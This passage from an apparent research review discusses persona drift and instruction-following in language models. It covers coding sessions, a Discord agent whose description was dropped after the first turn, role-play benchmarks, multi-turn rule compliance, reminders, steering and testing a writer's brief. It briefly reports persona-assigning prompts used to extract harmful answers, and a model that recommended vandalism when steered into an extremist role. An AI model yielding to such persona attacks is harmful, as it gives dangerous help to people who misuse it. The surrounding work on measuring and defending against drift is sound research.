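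The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over all sessions was 0.17 points with the main judge and −0.12 with another. The negative gap would mean a slight shift toward the assistant. Word counts, which involved no judge, supported a real change in the 1,242-turn session, where answers after the real text contained less hedging and more named favourites.

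#### Whether the two studies disagree

Lu and colleagues scored the models' coding replies, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions, which resemble the messages that caused drift in Lu and colleagues' study. A model could keep its usual manner while fixing a bug and then talk about itself more freely when asked. This resolves most of the conflict between the two studies. But the latest message cannot fully explain the drift, because the models answered the same question differently depending on whether code or filler came before it.

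Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, appear in both studies. Llama did not drift in either study's coding conversations, though Ding and colleagues tested it on only one session. Qwen stayed near the assistant end of the axis while coding, but its average gap on the side questions was 0.47, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions.

The two measures may also capture different things. One uses a model's internal activations, and the other uses the judged tone of a text. Ding and colleagues could not reproduce the change in tone by altering a model's activations along one direction. Nobody appears to have applied both measures to coding replies and side questions from the same sessions, so part of the disagreement is unresolved.

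### When the description disappears

A persona can also vanish because of a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated an agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and answered its owner on the chat service Discord. Between messages, the software sent Paul automatic prompts, called heartbeats, to check whether anything needed attention. One day Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else.

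The agent lost its persona because the software sent Paul's description only on the first turn. A language model keeps nothing between turns, so the software has to send the system prompt and the conversation again each time, but it sent only the conversation after that. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive checks had worn the persona away. With the description in the system prompt, however, the agent never failed in 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

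In a controlled experiment, the agent stayed in its role in all 20 sessions when the description was present on every turn. When the description was missing after the first turn, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by treating Paul as a third party or ignoring the person writing to it. Sessions with fifteen heartbeats went no worse than sessions with one.

The Paul persona sometimes persisted without the description. None of 20 sessions showed the confusion when the description went missing after a conversation with a person that was rich in details about Paul. Putting the description back also restored the persona, even within the same conversation.

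Some failures did not show until the agent was asked about its identity. When the user did not address it by name, the agent replied normally in all ten sessions, but it identified itself as Claude every time it was asked who was speaking.

"Claude" is the assistant default, so the model again reverted to that default. The trained default may not be the only cause, because the coding software's own system prompt, about 27,000 characters long, remained in place and may have supplied an identity. The study covers only one model and one piece of software.

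### Characters that hold steady

Some personas do not fade. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters in 40 stories and scripts. Each character had a detailed description of traits, relationships and goals. The models continued each story in character from partway through, for a median of 18 rounds.

At five points, the researchers interviewed a copy of each character about its traits, relationships and knowledge. Average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical character's score did not decline. When GPT-5.5 played the same stories without the descriptions, it at first inferred what the characters were like from the scenes so far, but its answers moved away from the descriptions as the story grew.

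The stories were much shorter than 102 rounds, contained no requests for recipes, and used newer models, which could explain why these characters lasted and Gaston did not. The averages also don't show that 17% to 34% of characters, depending on the model, failed the researchers' full check that the persona was present.

#### Saying and doing

A character can describe itself correctly and still act like the model that plays it. Isolde, in one of the stories, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview, but when the story called for force, she chose a more cautious course. The model also chose caution when her description was removed.

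Zhang and colleagues compared 2,824 such choices by characters who had passed the check. They ranked actions on a scale from giving way to crossing a line, which meant using force, threats, theft or deception. When the description called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time. When it called for waiting or pressing a point, this happened only 3% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the scale, which has more actions milder than crossing a line than milder than waiting or pressing a point.

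The stories as a whole also became more cautious. Only 7 of 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. This default affects how characters act throughout, even though the way they describe themselves doesn't drift. For example, a nurse may still call himself brusque in the last scene despite having treated his patients gently from the start.

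### Plain rules over fifty turns

Formatting and style rules don't require a model to maintain a character, so they provide a simpler test of the effect of conversation length. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) took rules from real conversations, such as to be snarky in every response or to avoid pronouns. It kept only rules that models seldom follow unprompted, so nearly all of them go against the models' defaults. Eleven models then answered 50 everyday questions in a row, and a judge checked whether each reply followed every rule in force.

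| Rules in force | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

A reply counted as a success only if it followed all three rules, so the larger fall does not mean that compliance with each rule fell faster. If compliance with each rule fell from 90% to 64% and failures were independent, compliance with all three would fall from 73% to 26%.

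The last row also exaggerates the harm of adding rules gradually, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. Even allowing for this, models did worse after the third rule was added than when they had received all three at the start.

Replacing a rule brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation does not prevent a model from following a new instruction. Accuracy then fell again, often more steeply than after the first turn. The scores measure only whether a reply followed the rules, but a reply that is no longer snarky probably looks much like an ordinary one.

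Accuracy can fall much faster when every turn adds requirements. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) gave four open models scheduling and seating puzzles and added one to three constraints per turn. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 93% of the time on the first turn and 40% on the tenth.

In one variant, a program pointed out errors and let the models try again. In at least 98% of the errors that remained, the model's running list of constraints was consistent, but its answer broke one of them. For example, a model might record that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday and then schedule him for Tuesday. Kawada describes this as forgetting, though a model could also have every constraint in view and still fail to solve the puzzle.

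### Explanations of drift

#### Weakening attention to the system prompt

Ko and Geiping report that in experiments by Kenneth Li and colleagues, LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. Li's group offered an early explanation in 2024, attributing the drift partly to attention decay, in which the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation gets longer.

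Attention decay fits the gradual fading of Gaston and the others, and the recovery in SEQUOR when a new rule appears in the latest message. But decay alone would not make recipes do more damage than an interview of the same length. It also cannot explain the gap in the coding sessions, where the filler was as long as the real text and the shift did not grow with time.

#### Imitation of earlier replies

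Models may also continue in the manner of the conversation so far. This would explain why task conversations weaken a character more than interviews do, and why one conversation full of details about Paul sustained the character without his description. In the coding sessions, text from an unrelated session shifted the models about as much as text from their own session, and text from Claude Code shifted them roughly twice as much as text from Codex CLI. Both results suggest the models were responding to the style of the text.

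A model can also imitate the other speaker. In Ko and Geiping's debates, each model settled into its own style when it debated a copy of itself. When different models debated, their styles moved toward each other, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its opponents, which took up its habit of commenting on the debate, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model playing a brusque nurse might similarly become more polite by imitating a very polite user.

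Imitating its earlier replies should help a model keep a persona as long as those replies are in character, so imitation alone does not explain why the characters also faded in interviews. Small errors that persist could explain it. Suppose a model follows a rule perfectly at first, has a 0.6% chance of breaking it on each later turn, and then copies its own mistake for the rest of the conversation. By turn 50, it would be breaking the rule in about a quarter of conversations, close to the average fall in SEQUOR, even though the instruction itself never became weaker. Average scores cannot show whether this happens, so researchers would have to check whether a model that breaks a rule once keeps breaking it in the same conversation.

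#### Topic

Lu and colleagues' data best support the explanation that drift depends on the subject of the latest message. This also explains why drift goes in both directions. Practical requests elicit the assistant's usual manner, which keeps an ordinary assistant in place and moves Gaston toward it. Questions about feelings and inner life move the assistant away from that manner. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked the same test questions after every length of history, and the answers still changed. The subject of the latest message cannot explain that change, so the earlier conversation must also have some effect.

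These explanations are compatible, and current evidence does not show how much each contributes. A direct test would keep the system prompt, the final question and the length of the conversation fixed, and rewrite only the model's earlier replies. In one version the nurse would be brusque throughout, and in the other he would sound like an ordinary assistant. If the next answer differed greatly between the two, imitation would be the main cause. If he softened about equally in both, and more so when the test was repeated with longer conversations, weakening attention would be more likely.

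## What helps specified traits hold

If ten traits fail independently, each must hold in about 99.5% of outputs for all ten to hold in 95% of them (0.995^10 ≈ 0.95). If twenty traits each hold in 98% of outputs, all twenty hold in only about two-thirds of them (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). These figures would change if the failures were correlated, but the full set can never hold more often than its least reliable trait.

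An average compliance score can hide the trait a model follows least often. Suppose a model meets each of thirty requirements in the writer's brief 99% of the time, but makes the nurse a man, as the brief also requires, in only half of its stories. Its average is 97.4%, yet only about 37% of its stories meet the whole brief. If it made the nurse a man in 90% of stories, the average would rise by only 1.3 points, but about 67% of stories would meet the whole brief.

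Requests that the model would have met anyway also raise averages. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, had a model write constraints that fitted two similar articles, such as ending with a reflection on the wider importance of the events. Another article, written without access to the constraints, already met 50% to 60% of them. When the researchers replaced those with harder ones in a set of news-writing tasks, GPT-5 Mini's compliance fell from 95% to 78%.

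A specified trait can disappear because the model stops using the instruction or because the model's default overrides it. Some interventions restore the instruction and others counter the default, so a method that works for one problem may do little for the other.

### Repeating the instructions

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions just before the model answers. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), models answered questions about images in conversations of up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user added up to six rules for all later answers, such as a limit on sentence length. Also copying every rule to the end of the input raised the share of rules followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

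| Model | Rules only where first given | Rules repeated at the end | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% | 89% |

The copies of the rules added no new information, so many of the failures must have come from trouble finding the rules or continuing to apply them. On a stricter measure of whether a model reliably followed all the rules, the average rose only from 16% to 43%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may have less to gain.

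The rules in this test were scattered through a conversation. The writer's brief already lists its requirements in one place, so repeating them might help less, unless a very long text, such as two novels, came between the brief and the model's answer.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested a reminder for models that had to follow a formatting rule while doing another task. The improved prompt stated the rule separately, emphasised it and repeated it at the end, and compliance returned to between 90% and 100%. Because the prompt made all three changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much the repetition contributed. The reminder also became unreliable when several rules applied together, as they do in a long brief.

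Repeating the constraints did not detectably help in Tang's programming tasks. One model turned the constraints into a design document, and a second wrote the program from it. With Claude Opus as the second model, the programs met 94.4% of constraints whether or not Opus also received the original list. With DeepSeek, they met 98.5% with the list and 95.8% without it. Each condition had only about a dozen programs, and the design document already passed on most of the constraints, so this is weak evidence. But it fits Tang's main results, which random forgetting explains poorly.

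If forgetting is the cause, a reminder should help most with requests that go against the model's default, because a model that forgets such a request will rarely fulfill it anyway. None of these experiments compared these requests with ones that match the default, so this prediction is untested.

### Reminders during a conversation

A reminder can also interrupt persona drift. After long coding sessions, Ding and colleagues inserted a scripted "anchor" exchange of about 78 tokens. It reminded the model that AI assistants like itself have no aesthetic preferences, and showed it how to answer a request for a single command. On the five personal questions about coding, nearly every model then scored close to the maximum for an assistant-like manner. The effect did not detectably fade over the stretch of conversation they tested.

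The anchor told models to disclaim preferences, and the questions asked about preferences, so part of the gain is models following a fresh instruction. Models that had barely drifted also moved to the top of the scale. On four other output formats, the anchor improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no mention of a persona did just as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the anchor works as a general reset. This particular reset would be harmful for the brusque nurse, because it restores the assistant's manner rather than the nurse's.

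In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested reminders of an assigned persona. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated the latest exchange for 18 symptoms, which gave a total between 0 and 54.

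Some conversations had no reminder. In others, the student model received either two sentences telling it to remember its persona or the full description again. These reminders came on a fixed schedule or whenever the score moved too far from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model compared each symptom's current rating with its starting rating, then wrote a short instruction about what the student should express more or less.

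| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period when reminders could have an effect. Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear overall advantage, so the monitoring was useful mainly for deciding what the reminder should contain.

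Specific corrections almost stopped the decline once they began. The score still fell by 8 points, but most of that loss came before the first correction, which could arrive only after the eighth message. Starting earlier might have preserved more of the persona, but the researchers did not test this.

The effect of the reminders also faded quickly. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. When reminders repeated the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next if a reminder came between them, and fell by 5.2 points if none did. Part of that difference comes from the steep decline at the start, before any reminders.

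Repeating the full description reminded the model of anything it might have forgotten, but worked much less well than specific corrections, even though the corrections were no more frequent. Leins and colleagues suggest that the model may retain a description without acting on the relevant part of it. For the nurse, "remember that you are brusque" might therefore be less effective than an instruction to cut short the next patient who complains about the food.

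The 87% figure probably overstates how faithful the portrayals were. The correcting model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so its corrections could raise the score by targeting those symptoms. A portrayal in which the student fidgets in every message would score well on this measure but still be a caricature.

The target was also the student's own behaviour at the start of the conversation. As Leins and colleagues note, stable behaviour is not necessarily valid. If the model began with a stereotype of people with ADHD, the corrections would have preserved it.

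### Planning, checking and trying again

For single answers with many constraints, Vasileva tested three ways to use more computation, each on three models.

Prompting models to plan before writing made no difference. With eight constraints, the fitted curves give a compliance rate of 64% per constraint for both the planning prompt and a control prompt of equal length. Two of the three models always wrote the plan and the third did so 56% of the time, so skipped plans are not the main reason the prompt had no effect.

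Some models did better when asked to check and revise their answers. The share of answers that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude Opus 4.7.

Vasileva also generated five answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. If attempts were independent, a model with a 20% chance of success would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). At best, the extra attempts raised success by 22 to 24 percentage points, where independent attempts would have raised it by more than 50. The five answers were almost always worded differently, but they tended to fail in the same way. Revision and retries let models handle one or two more constraints before joint success fell below 50%.

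Retries help against a strong default only if the requested trait sometimes appears. If a model makes the nurse a man in half of its stories, and the stories are independent, five attempts will include at least one male nurse 97% of the time. But Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture when asked for "a woman mover", so five more attempts might also produce only men.

Someone must also pick out the successful answer. A program can count words or search code for a banned library, but judging brusqueness takes a reader or another model, and models tend to be lenient. When Tang had Claude Opus audit finished programs, it wrongly excused violations 29 times and reported violations that didn't exist 11 times. Tang therefore recommends checking with fixed rules. Tang also suggests step-by-step guidance for constraints that go against a model's habits, but did not test this.

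### Pushing against the default

Reminders and retries leave the model's default unchanged. Dai and colleagues tested two methods meant to change the default in Qwen-Image without retraining, using the neutral prompts from their benchmark, such as "a mover helping with relocation".

One method has a language model rewrite image prompts to make the pictures less stereotypical. The model added "regardless of gender" to a prompt for a picture of a mover when it was told that the stereotype was about gender, but described the mover's work clothes when it wasn't told.

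The other method, embedding steering, changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the generator. If *E* converts text into these numbers and *e* represents the neutral prompt, the steered version is

e′ = e + 2 × [E(anti-stereotype text) − E(stereotype text)]

For the mover, the two texts might be the same prompt written once with "woman" and once with "man". The method subtracts one from the other, which leaves roughly the difference between "woman" and "man", and adds that difference to the neutral prompt.

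A method could avoid a stereotype by drawing something else entirely, so the researchers scored both the bias and the match with the prompt:

S = 100 × average of [Y × (1 − b/5)]

Here *b* is a model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how stereotypical the picture is, and *Y* is 1 if the picture shows the requested scene and 0 otherwise. Without intervention, Qwen-Image scored 27.4.

| Stereotype information given to the method | Change with rewriting | Change with the best steering |
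|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | Not tested |
| The stereotype recorded for that prompt | +8.6 | +9.5 |
| The closest match from a search | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| The closest match, with the prompt's own entry removed | −1.2 | −1.7 |

The search found the right stereotype for only 40% of prompts. When the researchers removed the entry for that stereotype, the search usually returned a different one, which did not help.

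Even the successful methods reduced the share of pictures that showed the requested scene, from 87.5% to 67.5% with the best steering and to 80.4% with rewriting. In a smaller sample, a second judge model also rated the pictures as less stereotyped, but the combined score did not improve significantly.

A writer who asks for a male nurse already knows which default to counter, but must still find the defaults that affect whatever the brief leaves open, such as the patients' ages and the surgeon's race. Dai and colleagues did not apply either method to explicit requests that had failed. Steering might make models follow a request for "a woman mover" more reliably, but that is untested.

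#### Holding the assistant in place

Steering can also protect a default. Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping to keep models near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. For internal activations *h*, an axis direction *v* and a threshold *τ*, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the activations are. If the threshold is 5, the rule adds three units of the assistant direction when the value is 2 and makes no change when it is above 5. The researchers set the threshold close to the assistant's usual value and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

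Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assign a persona to obtain harmful answers. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The settings were chosen using these same tests, so the results on new tasks could be somewhat worse.

Capping could weaken a persona that someone has legitimately assigned. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the assistant persona, the models took on roles more fully. Qwen, asked to play a debugger, stopped giving its own name and introduced itself as an experienced developer called Alex Carter. Steering toward the assistant persona softened the roles, so that Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts instead of vandalism.

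That softening is desirable for an extremist but not for a brusque nurse, whose manner also differs from the assistant's. The researchers did not test whether capped models can still play harmless but disagreeable characters. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, so most people who write prompts for commercial models could not use it.

### Training on harder requests

Long lists of constraints would need fewer repairs if models met each constraint more reliably. Kutomanov summarises two attempts to train for this. RECAST fine-tuned models on examples with more than the usual ten constraints, and the models became better at following complex instructions. AdvancedIF used reinforcement learning that rewarded an answer only if it met every item on a checklist, which raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

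Training can also help models keep a persona. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), as cited by Leins and colleagues, reduced persona inconsistency by more than 55% by rewarding models for staying consistent over several turns.

The choice of training examples could limit these gains. Developers often create constraints by having a model extract them from an existing article, which guarantees that at least one answer can satisfy them all. Sharma and colleagues point out that the constraints may then contain so much of the article that a model can satisfy them by copying them into its answer. Rewarding such copying would teach the model to mention a trait instead of building a character around it.

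Constraints that fit many articles reduce the copying, but models already meet about half of them by default, and rewarding a model for meeting those does little to change its behavior. For models to write a male nurse more reliably when asked, the training examples would probably need to include requests that go against the default. The summaries of RECAST and AdvancedIF do not report results for such requests separately, so it is unclear whether models improved on them.

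### A test for a list of traits

The writer can test this brief to see whether the nurse keeps the specified traits. A general benchmark score cannot show that.

The test starts by measuring the model's default for each trait. The writer removes the words that request the trait, keeps the rest of the brief, since the other requirements may change the default, and generates a few hundred stories. For a chat character, the writer measures the default after a conversation as long as the real one will be.

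The writer then requests the trait and its opposite under the same instruction load. Some traits, such as a love of boxing, have no natural opposite, so for the second request the writer could use a hobby the model often gives to nurses. Wording each request several ways would guard against a result that depends on one phrase.

Each story needs a label for what it contains, not only a pass or fail. Programs can check word limits and banned phrases. For manner and personality, people should rate a sample of the stories to check whether a judge model agrees with them.

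A summary can reveal which traits appear in only a few lines of a text. Sharma and colleagues had a model shorten each article to a quarter of its length, then checked again whether it met the constraints. GPT-5 Mini's compliance on the harder constraints fell from 78% to 47%, and Llama 3 8B's from 38% to 11%. Some loss is harmless, because a good summary leaves out many details. But if a short summary of the story no longer suggests that the nurse is brusque, he was probably brusque in only a line or two.

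The results should include the rate for each trait, its default, the congruence gap and the share of stories in which every trait holds.

To be 95% confident that a trait holds at least 99.5% of the time, the writer would need about 600 stories without a failure. Testing the joint rate directly takes far fewer stories. If 59 in a row show all ten traits, the writer can be 95% confident that the full set holds at least 95% of the time. If some of them fail, the writer needs each trait's separate rate to find the cause.

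What to try next depends on when the trait fails. If the nurse is reliably a man with a one-line brief but not with thirty-one requirements, the writer could repeat at the end that he is a man, or shorten the list. If he often becomes a woman even with the one-line brief, a reminder probably won't be enough. The writer could then describe him more specifically, generate several stories and keep one that fits, or try a different model. After any change, the writer should rerun the whole test, because fixing one trait can weaken another.
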